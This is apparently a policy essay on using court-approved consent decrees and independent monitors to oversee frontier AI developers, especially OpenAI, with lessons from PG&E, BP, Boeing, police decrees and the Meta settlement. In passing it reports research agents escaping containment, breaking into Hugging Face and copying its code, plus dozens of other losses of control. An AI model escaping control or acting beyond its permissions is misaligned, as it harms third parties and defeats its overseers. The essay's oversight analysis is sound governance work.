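A good decree would use all three types of clause. Specific conditions would cover the most dangerous decisions, and a framework copied into the decree would cover routine testing. The general duty to keep reasonable safeguards would let the monitor raise problems the specific terms missed, and the parties could then negotiate a new condition.

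### When the experts disagree

A judge may have to decide a technical dispute without technical training. In the Friday example, the monitor might say that longer tests would have revealed a dangerous ability, and the developer might reply that those tests would have given the model help that no real attacker could provide.

The judge should give different weight to different parts of the monitor's finding. The judge can safely rely on the monitor about whether the testers stopped after an hour if it attaches the logs, since that is a matter of record. The monitor's view on whether the model would have succeeded within a week is a prediction, and it deserves less deference unless other experts can repeat the work behind it. The judge decides whether an hour of testing satisfies the decree, since that is a question of interpretation.

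Rule 53 lets the parties agree beforehand, with the judge's approval, that a special master's factual findings will stand unless they are clearly wrong. A decree could apply that standard to the monitor's findings about records and leave the monitor's predictions open to full review.

Judges can also appoint neutral experts, under Federal Rule of Evidence 706 or section 730 of California's Evidence Code. Judge William Alsup appointed an economist, James Kearl, to independently estimate damages in Oracle's copyright and patent case against Google. In the 1990s another federal judge, Sam Pointer, appointed four scientists to examine whether silicone breast implants caused disease. The scientists found no good evidence that the implants did, but the process took about two years. For an AI developer, the judge should choose a small panel when the decree begins and pay its members to be available.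 The panel could then have five days to answer a single written question, such as whether a longer test would probably have changed the result.

Alsup used a simpler method when he supervised the criminal probation of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility. His *Request for Critiques* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021) gave the company and its monitor about three weeks to identify misleading or incomplete passages in each other's final reports. Each critique could be up to 20 pages, with 10 pages of exhibits, and both would be public. He also asked PG&E to say whether two specific statements by the monitor were true. This method narrows a dispute quickly but doesn't resolve it.

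A monitor also has to consider how others might use its report. PG&E's monitor said that his final report contained candid comments and that he was not claiming to make factual findings for any litigation. That probably made the report more useful to the company's managers than to a judge deciding whether to punish the company.

The proof the judge needs depends on the decision. Extending a hold for a week prevents harm with limited disruption, so a serious unanswered doubt could be enough. Contempt is a finding of disobedience, so the plaintiff should have to prove it to a higher standard.

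### PG&E's monitor

PG&E's probation shows what a monitor with broad access to a dangerous operation can achieve. In September 2010 one of the company's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. A jury convicted PG&E of six felonies in 2016, and in January 2017 a court ordered a monitorship as part of five years' probation. The monitor was Mark Filip, a former federal judge working at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis.

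The original assignment covered 15 technical requirements for the gas business, the company's ethics programme and its wider safety efforts. Filip's team attended pressure tests and inspected upgrades. It confirmed that PG&E had tested 540 miles of pipeline against a goal of 500, and upgraded 397 miles against a requirement of 300. Between the San Bruno explosion and the final report in November 2021, no customer died or was injured in a gas pipeline explosion. PG&E had begun some of these reforms before Filip arrived, so the monitor deserves only part of the credit.

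Alsup added wildfires to the monitor's original assignment after PG&E's equipment started deadly fires in 2017 and 2018, and in April 2019 he ordered the team to inspect the company's work in the field. Filip sent him the first results that July in *Monitor's Report on PG&E Vegetation Management* (2019). More than half of the inspected sections of power line failed to meet the standards of PG&E's enhanced tree-clearing programme. According to AP, the team found more than 400 cases in which contractors had failed to trim or remove hazardous trees, including three that were touching electrical lines or within a foot of them.

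PG&E rewrote its instructions and retrained its workers within weeks, and the team's unannounced inspections showed an improvement. In autumn 2019, 98.6% of the trees that could hit a line met the enhanced standards, and by 2021 99.5% did. But most high-risk areas had not yet had the enhanced work, and a single tree can start a fire. In the areas with only routine trimming, the team found 323 problems along about 139 miles of line in 2021. If those miles were typical, the 25,500 miles that PG&E had classed as high-risk would have had nearly 60,000 problems.

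The monitor also found problems that counting trees would not have revealed. In October 2020 it told Alsup that PG&E had been doing most of its enhanced work on lines its own risk models rated less dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *PG&E didn’t prioritize meaningfully reducing fire risk, monitor says*, 2020). PG&E's new chief risk officer then set up a committee to put the most dangerous lines first. Courthouse News reported that the monitor had also found missing and inaccurate data in the database PG&E used to track its tree work, even though five of the company's felony convictions had concerned record-keeping.

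PG&E largely met the numerical targets in its state-approved wildfire plan, but its equipment still caused deadly fires. Some of the main targets also fell from year to year. A monitor therefore needs to be able to say when a target is the wrong one.

In *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), Alsup wrote that he "must acknowledge failure" after five years of trying to rehabilitate the company. By his count, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires during its probation, which burned nearly 1.5 million acres, destroyed or damaged 23,956 structures and killed 113 people. KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'* put the deaths at 111.

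These totals are a poor measure of the monitor's work on wildfires because, according to the monitor's own figures, about 106 of the deaths came in the fires of 2017 and 2018, before the field inspections began. PG&E argued in its *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021) that its grid had become fundamentally safer, partly because of the court and the monitor. But its equipment was still associated with at least one catastrophic fire every year.

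PG&E's power shutoffs show the difference between advice and an order. After the 2017 fires, Alsup proposed making the company turn off lines threatened by hazardous trees before windstorms. PG&E objected strongly, partly because customers depended on the power, and Alsup reluctantly urged the shutoffs instead of ordering them. PG&E later adopted them voluntarily. In 2019, despite severe storms, none of its distribution lines, the local lines that serve customers, caused a fire. After customers complained about lost power, the company relaxed its rules for which lines to turn off. In 2020 a tree hit a line that was still on and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. An order would at least have forced PG&E to ask the judge before weakening the rules.

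The Dixie Fire of July 2021 came from a similar reluctance to turn off the power. PG&E learned at dawn that two of the three customers on a ten-mile line had lost electricity. Its worker did not reach the fault for more than nine hours, and by then a tree leaning on a live wire had caught fire. The third customer had battery backup, so turning off the line would have inconvenienced nobody. Alsup thought PG&E preferred to keep the power on until it knew of an actual or imminent fire. An AI developer that waits for proof of an escape before stopping a test would make the same mistake. A decree should therefore require the developer to stop a test when it cannot promptly rule out an escape.

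Probation ended in January 2022. Alsup had invited prosecutors to seek an extension, ABC10 reported, but they declined, and he would not extend it on his own. PG&E later got another monitor under a judgment over the Dixie Fire. The PG&E Monitor's *Annual Compliance Report* describes more clearly defined duties, including checking the company against stated yearly commitments and sampling the company's own inspections.

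### BP's process safety monitor

BP's monitor had a narrower job. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. BP's plea agreement required a process safety monitor, an ethics monitor and an independent auditor, according to the US Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and leaks in industrial operations.

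Offshore's *BP, US government resolve all criminal charges, SEC claims* reported that a process safety monitor would review BP's deepwater drilling in the Gulf for four years and recommend improvements. The review included the barriers meant to prevent a major accident, according to vLex's *The State Of Environmental Crime Enforcement*. The monitor would give its findings to the government, but its mandate gave it no power to stop a well.

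Little public information exists about the process safety monitor's findings. BP (2016) stated in an annual report that this monitor delivered a report in July 2015, two and a half years after the court imposed the sentence, and that neither monitor identified any violations of the probation terms or the remedial order that year. This is the company's own account. BP described the ethics monitor's recommendations in more detail, including how it agreed an action plan with that monitor and sent it to the Justice Department. According to an internal BP presentation, the process safety monitor's term ended at the beginning of 2018.

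BP had no second disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf while the monitor was in place. This is weak evidence that the monitor helped, because such disasters are so rare that BP might have avoided one without it, and because BP, its regulators and the rest of the industry also changed their drilling practices after the spill. In September 2022, well after the monitor's term had ended, a fire at a BP refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers, but the monitor had never been responsible for BP's refineries.

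### Boeing without a monitor

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration about software on the 737 Max, after two crashes that killed 346 people. The department agreed to defer the prosecution for three years, and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, improve its compliance programme and report on its own progress. The department decided against an independent monitor, partly because it believed that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

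On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing when the plane left Boeing's factory. In May the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to create and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud.

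Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. He objected to the role of the government's diversity policy in the choice of monitor, and to terms that sidelined the court in selecting and supervising the monitor. In May 2025 Boeing and the government reached a new agreement that did not include a guilty plea. Boeing committed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $455 million for compliance, safety and quality, and to hire a compliance consultant instead of a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He doubted that the agreement served the public interest but concluded that he had little power to stop it.

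No court-supervised monitor started work at Boeing, so the case can only show the limits of self-reporting. Even that evidence is weaker than it first appears, because a monitor appointed in 2021 would probably have reviewed the anti-fraud programme rather than aircraft assembly, and might never have looked at the bolts. Similarly, an AI developer could accept a monitor over misleading public statements, as California's fraud theory might suggest, while its test environments go uninspected.

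### What the police studies measure

There are too few corporate cases to tell what would have happened without a monitor. Police departments allow a better comparison because the federal government has intervened in many of them in different ways.

The most relevant study, *Going Local* (Goh, 2020), examines whether federal intervention reduces killings by the police. Goh followed more than 900 departments from 2000 to 2016, including 36 that had experienced some federal intervention. Because official figures miss about half of these deaths, she used Fatal Encounters, an independent database compiled from public records, news reports and contributions from the public.

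Departments with both a consent decree and a court-appointed monitoring team had 29% fewer deaths. Deaths did not change significantly under decrees without a monitor. Federal investigations were associated with a 27% reduction. Technical assistance letters, which recommend reforms but don't require them, were followed by an 85% increase. Goh suggests that departments may have seen the letters as a mild reprimand, although she says the cause is unknown.

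The results fit the idea that a promise works better when somebody checks it, but they do not prove it. The government did not choose departments at random. It often investigated after an unusually bad period, so deaths might have fallen anyway. The 36 departments also divide into several small groups, so a few unusual cities could influence the result for any one type of intervention. In a department with seven deaths a year, a 29% reduction means two fewer. For decrees without monitors, "no significant change" could mean the group had too few departments to detect one.

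Other evidence is mixed. Samuel Walker, a scholar of police reform, credits the federal programme with more accountability than any earlier reform effort. *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, finds no appreciable effect on police conduct in Chicago, which has had a monitor since 2019. That assessment was preliminary, and the decree was still in progress.

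*Policing the Police* (2020), by Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer, found that federal investigations of police departments generally reduced homicides and other crime. But in five cities where the investigation followed a killing that had attracted intense public attention, crime rose sharply, with an estimated total of almost 900 additional homicides over two years. Officers in those cities appear to have cut back their contact with the public. The study concerns investigations rather than monitors, but an AI developer under investigation could react similarly, for example by running fewer dangerous tests and learning less about its models.

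Goh's 29% figure cannot predict how a monitor would affect OpenAI. A police department has thousands of officers in the same city for decades, while a developer can replace its models and rearrange its research teams within months. Police decrees also take a long time to work, and the one in Los Angeles lasted from 2001 to 2013. The study doesn't separate the effects of a monitor's advice, its public reports and the threat of a hearing, so a judge cannot use it to decide which powers to include in a decree.

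Police killings are also common enough for researchers to count, but major AI escapes are not. To tell whether its work made a difference, a monitor at a developer would have to track smaller failures from its first day, such as unauthorised internet connections per thousand hours of testing, and how long staff take to answer each alert.

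## Safety obligations by settlement instead of statute

A monitor can check only the duties that a decree contains. Legislatures usually set an industry's duties to the public, but a settlement lets an attorney general and a single company set that company's duties, subject to a judge's review.

### Who has asked for this

Florida has come closest, with its September request that OpenAI develop new models only with independent approval. Days before California's suit, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits went further, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt AI development, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav. Someone would still need to verify a halt, because a company can train a model without outsiders noticing.

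Another approach would base the obligations on the companies' own promises. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, examines the business structures of the leading AI companies and ways to enforce their missions. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim to work for the benefit of humanity. A company would find it hard to argue that the state invented a duty written in the company's own charter. But no judge could hold a company in contempt for failing to benefit humanity, so someone would have to translate the mission into specific rules about training and testing.

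The campaign group Not For Private Gain, whose writers work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wants existing promises to work better. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI to disclose when its safety committee had delayed a model, what staff the committee had, and how it learned of security incidents. A monitor would ask the same questions, but OpenAI can ignore them when they come from a campaign group.

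### OpenAI's restructuring agreements

OpenAI's promises of October 2025 are the closest thing to a negotiated safety decree over a frontier AI developer. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that controlled a business. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to leave the nonprofit as a minority shareholder with no control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities. When California's investigation and negotiations ended, its attorney general said they had taken a year and a half.

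The two states dropped their opposition in return for about 20 commitments. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of the safety terms:

- The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It has an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
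- The committee's chair does not sit on the corporation's board but may attend all its meetings.
- The corporation publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

Delaware obtained similar terms in a separate document, including the nonprofit's continued access to OpenAI's research and resources (Cozen O'Connor, *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments*, 2025). The state must also receive advance notice of significant governance changes (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

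Enforcement is the weak part of California's agreement. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, but no judge approved the agreement, so breaking it is not contempt. The attorney general may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major changes such as a sale of control, so the state could not use that power to send engineers to inspect a test environment.

Shareholders might also be able to act. Tyler Whitmer, founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, discussed the agreements on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025). He thought a group holding at least 2% of the shares would now have a better chance of winning a suit that accused the directors of putting profit before safety. However, investors who want faster releases are unlikely to bring such a suit.

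### The committee in practice

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, gave the best public evidence of its work in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He recalled no resistance from the company.

The committee has used its power, which its critics had not been able to confirm before. But Kolter's testimony did not establish which models it delayed, for how long or why. The two delays could mean that the committee was careful, or that it missed another problem.

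The most persistent criticism is that the committee has no staff of its own. At the end of 2025 it had four part-time members and no permanent staff. When Not For Private Gain checked again in September 2026, it found no public sign of dedicated staff for overseeing the corporation, although the nonprofit had hired people to run its grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The corporation may have lent the committee employees under an unpublished services agreement, in which case they would be reviewing their own employer's work.

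Most of the committee's members also help run the company they oversee. For almost a year, Kolter was the only director who served only the nonprofit. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline. He and Kolter are two of eleven directors, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website. The site also highlights OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Adam D'Angelo, a director, owned shares. D'Angelo was on the safety committee when Whitmer described it in 2025. The conflict-of-interest rules in the Google judgment would probably bar someone with such an investment from a court's monitoring team.

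CalMatters asked OpenAI what other safeguards would preserve the nonprofit's independence but received no answer (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

California's agreement mentions halting releases, but the attack on Hugging Face involved a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The committee's broader mandate also covers model development, so it may have had the right to stop the tests, but OpenAI has never published how it defines "safety and security". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, though OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

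OpenAI had not published its first annual report by early September 2026, but the report was not yet overdue. The first major enforcement step came in November, when California sued the corporation and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The complaint's title page does not list the 2025 agreement among the legal grounds. The state may have relied on other grounds because the agreement set no penalties and left both sides free to bring other cases.

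### What a decree would add to the agreements

If a judge had entered the same commitments as a decree, California could have asked for a contempt hearing instead of starting a new case. The decree would still have needed clearer terms than "effective approval right," whose meaning lawyers could dispute for months. Wording such as "no test of this type may restart without the committee's written approval" would leave much less room for dispute.

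A monitor's engineers would also complement the committee, which can stop a release but has no engineers of its own. Under most designs the monitor could not stop anything itself, but a decree could require it to send urgent findings to the committee, and require the committee to answer in writing within three days. The committee's four part-time directors would then have technical advice that did not come from OpenAI's management, and they would have to explain why if they ignored it.

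On November 16, the day California sued, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would be the first outside assessors embedded in the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). A decree could turn such a voluntary pilot into a right of access that OpenAI could not withdraw.

### What the states got from Meta

Meta's settlement with the states shows what attorneys general can win from a technology company when they bargain together. They accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and of misleading the public about the harm. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled on August 26, 2026, soon after a federal trial began in Oakland.

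Official announcements put Meta's deal with 51 attorneys general at $17.1 billion over ten years, and the usual figure of $18 billion reportedly includes a separate settlement with Texas, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026). About 30% of the money depends on rivals such as TikTok and YouTube adopting equivalent protections and making matching payments.

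Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent changes these settings. It must also hide like counts by default, silence most notifications during school hours, and stop making false claims about its safety tools.

Under the settlement, an independent auditor will assess whether Meta has introduced the features and whether they work. A review that checked only whether the features exist would pass a time limit that every teenager can evade. Press accounts describe the auditor's task, but not whether it can enter offices, interview employees or report directly to the judge. Without those powers, the auditor would be closer to the assessors in Federal Trade Commission orders than to Google's technical committee.

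New Mexico and Florida refused to join the settlement with Meta, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. New Mexico went to trial and won an order that apparently relies on Meta's own reports, while the states that settled got an auditor for ten years. This is only one pair of cases, and the judges and claims differed, but the outcome fits the general rule that a court can approve broader terms in a settlement than it could impose after a trial.

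### The case for settling

Supporters of safety obligations by settlement rely on four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The record doesn't support the expectation that a settlement will be faster than a statute once a case reaches court. The Meta settlement came three years after the states filed and five years after their investigation began, according to a law scholar's article in DT Next, *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta's $17B settlement*. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, took about nine months from introduction to signature in 2025, or about twenty counting SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A settlement is quick only if the company wants one early. OpenAI had a reason to bargain without a lawsuit when it wanted permission to restructure, but it has less reason to hurry now.

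The claim about consent is stronger, because a company that agrees to a rule gives up most of its legal objections and is more likely to cooperate day to day. But Meta agreed when the states were talking about penalties of hundreds of billions of dollars. A company under that much pressure may consent to terms it plans to interpret as narrowly as possible.

A decree has the advantage of detail, because it can name the alert system, the network and the person who signs, whereas a legislature has to write rules that suit every developer. Charles Sabel and William Simon give the fullest defence of this approach in *Destabilization Rights* (2004), an article about lawsuits over schools, prisons, police departments and other public institutions. They found that judges had moved away from issuing long lists of commands. In the newer cases, the parties negotiated general goals and ways of measuring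 progress, tried solutions, and revised the rules as they learned. The court's main contribution was to unsettle an institution that had become unresponsive.

That model suits frontier AI, where nobody knows the right containment rule for next year's models. But Sabel and Simon would let a court intervene only when an institution performs badly and there is a political blockage, meaning that voters and legislators have no effective way to correct the failure. Their examples are public bodies whose victims have little political power. The case for treating OpenAI this way depends on whether ordinary politics has failed, and state legislatures have passed several AI laws since 2025. Congress's inaction is better evidence of a blockage, though a judge might reasonably see it as a choice.

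The fourth claim, that lawsuits produce evidence legislators would not otherwise get, has held up well. Kolter's account of the two delays came from a trial. After California began to investigate, OpenAI told the state about more than 80 losses of control. According to National Law Review's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*, former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that the company designed its software to increase use even if that harmed users' mental health.

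But settling early reduces this benefit, because everyone learns less and the plaintiffs know less about what to ask for. Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify when Meta settled, so the jury and the public never heard him. A decree could recover some of the lost information by requiring the developer to publish a statement of agreed facts, or at least to give the monitor everything it had collected for the lawsuit.

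### Rules without legislators

*Democracy by Decree* (2003), by Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod, two law professors who had once brought environmental lawsuits, is the best-known case against governing this way. The book covers decrees that bound state and local governments. One, on special education in New York City, began with a 1979 lawsuit over delays in helping disabled children and grew into detailed control of the city's schools that outlasted several mayors. Sandler and Schoenbrod argued that power passed to a small group of plaintiffs' lawyers, officials and court-appointed experts who met in private. When voters replaced a mayor, the new one inherited the decree. Officials sometimes welcomed a decree because it protected their budgets and gave them someone else to blame.

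They wanted judges to enforce rights without managing policy, and to let newly elected officials revise what their predecessors had signed. A 2005 bill in Congress, which did not pass, would have let state and local governments seek to end a decree after four years or when the official who agreed to it left office.

The democratic problem with a decree binding OpenAI is on the plaintiff's side, because the company's directors, unlike a city's mayor, are not elected. An attorney general enforces laws that others wrote, but would be writing new ones in a settlement. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. If California's attorney general now obtained a monitor from OpenAI, the attorney general would have secured from one company something close to what the governor had refused to require of every company the bill covered. Newsom objected to the bill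 as a whole, particularly its focus on the largest models, so his veto did not specifically reject audits. Still, legislators had held hearings and taken comments from researchers, start-ups and the public, who would have far less opportunity to comment on a settlement.

A judge can reduce the problem by publishing the proposed decree and inviting comments before approving it, as federal judges must do in the Justice Department's civil antitrust settlements. The decree's duties should also be closely tied to the harm alleged in the complaint. A decree about escaped AI agents is easier to justify than one that sets how fast AI should advance.

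Another objection is that a decree would slow OpenAI while leaving Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI free to go faster. Customers and staff might move to those rivals, and the public would then face much the same risk from a different company.

The objection loses some force because lawyers for other companies read settlements. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog found in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the Federal Trade Commission's privacy settlements worked much like precedents, because companies studied them to learn what the agency expected. This influence would be weaker for expensive duties, which a rival has good reason to avoid until somebody sues it.

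Meta's conditional payments offer a more direct answer. Its time limit and night-time block work similarly, lasting five years but extending to ten if other platforms join. Under an AI decree, OpenAI could accept a review window of three working days before each release, and agree to seven once two named competitors had accepted the same. This would give the states a reason to pursue those competitors and OpenAI a reason to hope the states succeed.

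The last objection is that attorneys general may accept weak terms in exchange for a large payment, which is easier to publicise than a right to inspect activity logs. The Meta settlement partly supports this. Its money goes to state governments, with no binding duty to spend it on children, and the feed designed to hold users' attention remains the default, according to Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*. OpenAI's restructuring agreements involved a similar bargain, but without cash for the states. Whitmer saw them as much better than OpenAI's first proposal but worse than the old structure, under which the nonprofit controlled everything the business did, not just its safety and security decisions.

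The parties could guard against this by settling the safety terms before discussing money. The judge could also ask an independent expert to explain what the terms would have changed in July 2026. If they would have changed very little, the judge should hesitate to approve them.

### When a new official takes over

A settlement that depends on a government plaintiff can weaken after an election. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission voted three to two to accuse Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of offering a feature that could produce detailed fake reviews from very little input. Rytr accepted an order that barred it from selling any service for generating reviews, and the order became final that December. A year later, the president and the commission's majority had changed, and Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the case, was chairman. The commission withdrew the order,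 saying that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

The agency could cancel Rytr's order on its own because the order was administrative. It would have needed a judge's permission to cancel a consent decree. A judge might well agree if both sides asked, but the two sides would at least have to explain in public what had changed.

The Justice Department's policy on monitors has also changed repeatedly. In 2018 it told prosecutors to seek a monitor only when there was a clear need and the benefits outweighed the costs. In 2021 it withdrew any suggestion that monitors should be rare. The Criminal Division's memorandum of May 2025 again stressed cost and told prosecutors to tailor a monitor's work narrowly to the misconduct. These policies don't bind state attorneys general, but they matter to any plan that relies on a federal decree,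 since the department may negotiate a monitor one year and regard it as a burden the next.

The outcome in Minneapolis is more encouraging. The city agreed to a federal decree over its police in January 2025, but the judge had not approved it when the new administration took office. The Justice Department asked him to dismiss the case in May, and he did. A separate agreement between the city and Minnesota's human rights department survived because a state judge had approved it in 2023 and the state still wanted it, so the city remained under an independent evaluator.

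The parties to an AI decree should get the judge's signature quickly. The decree should also have several plaintiffs from states with different politics, each able to enforce it alone. Florida's Republican attorney general and California's Democratic one, who have both sued OpenAI, are unlikely to lose interest at the same time.

### What the law already requires

Frontier AI is now subject to legislation, which was largely not the case in early 2025. Supporters often describe a decree as a way to create duties where no legislation exists, but that description no longer fits frontier AI.

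Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and protect whistleblowers. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Failing to follow the framework counts as a violation, so OpenAI's weaker policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, already has some legal force.

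New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Illinois' SB 315 is a related state measure.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with outside checks on AI. SB 813 would originally have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules on their independence. Such standards would help a judge choose a monitor, but they would not give the monitor a right to enter a particular company.

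The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, ask for access to its source code, and restrict its sale in Europe. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A regulator with these powers needs a court-appointed monitor much less than an American attorney general does. But the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

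Six technology executives signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Their companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their AI tools do not hack into systems in unintended ways, as Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported. These promises resemble those in a decree, but the accord is voluntary, so a court cannot hold a company in contempt for breaking it.

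The table compares these sources with the duties a decree could add.

| Subject | Existing duty | What a decree could add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California and New York require developers to publish and follow one | A dated version the developer cannot weaken alone, enforced by contempt |
| Containing models during tests | Frameworks must address risks from internal use, but the developer chooses the safeguards | Named network controls, permissions and logs |
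| Reporting escapes | California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, for a narrow list of incidents; New York allows 72 hours | Notice within 24 hours of any unauthorised internet access |
| Outside inspection | The European Commission can order evaluations; the White House accord promises auditors | A permanent team with a right to see records and question staff |
| Stopping a test or release | The European Commission can restrict a model in Europe | A temporary hold in the United States that also covers research models |

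The difference is greatest for incidents like the one in July. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An incident in which agents broke into another company and copied its code without hurting anyone might not qualify. A monitor with a right to hear about every unauthorised connection would be entitled to a report whether or not the incident met the statute's definition.

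Legislators could close these gaps. After the attack, OpenAI wrote to Newsom in favour of stronger rules under SB 53, including shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. If California passed such rules, they would bind OpenAI's competitors too, and the only remaining reason for a negotiated decree would be to fix whatever went wrong at OpenAI. The decree should allow for this possibility, perhaps with a clause that lets a statutory audit replace the monitor's work on the same subject, so that the developer does not pay two teams to read the same logs.

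### Whether federal law could override a decree

Congress can override state law, a power known as preemption. Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of different rules in fifty states. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute or a court's decree, but a federal law could. Leading the Future, a political group that received $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, supports candidates who oppose restrictive AI rules. One of them, the Kentucky Senate candidate Andy Barr, has said he favours blocking states from passing or enforcing their own AI regulations.

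The effect of a federal preemption law on a decree would depend on the law's wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man whose wife died in a boating accident sued the maker of the motor for failing to fit a propeller guard. Federal law barred states from having their own "law or regulation" on boat safety, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that those words did not cover his common law claims. California has written its nuisance and unfair competition rules into statutes, so a decree based on them would have less protection under similar language. A broad ban on any state "requirement" for AI developers would put the decree at greater risk.

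A developer's consent might help a decree survive federal preemption. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), customers sued the airline for devaluing their frequent flyer miles. Federal law barred states from regulating airlines' prices and services, so the Supreme Court threw out the claims under Illinois' consumer fraud law. But it let the customers sue for breach of contract, because the airline had taken on those obligations itself. An attorney general could argue that a decree is also a promise. The developer would answer that it made the promise to a state that was suing it under state law, and that a court order backed by contempt looks more like regulation than a ticket contract does. It is unclear which argument would win.

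Even if Congress left existing decrees alone, a new federal law would be a significant change that a developer could cite in asking the court to loosen its decree under the *Rufo* test. The parties could prepare for this by agreeing in advance that the core duties, such as containment, incident reports and the monitor's access, would continue as an ordinary contract if the decree lost its force. The state could still sue over a violation, but it would be back in the position it has been in since October 2025, with a written promise that no judge was already supervising.
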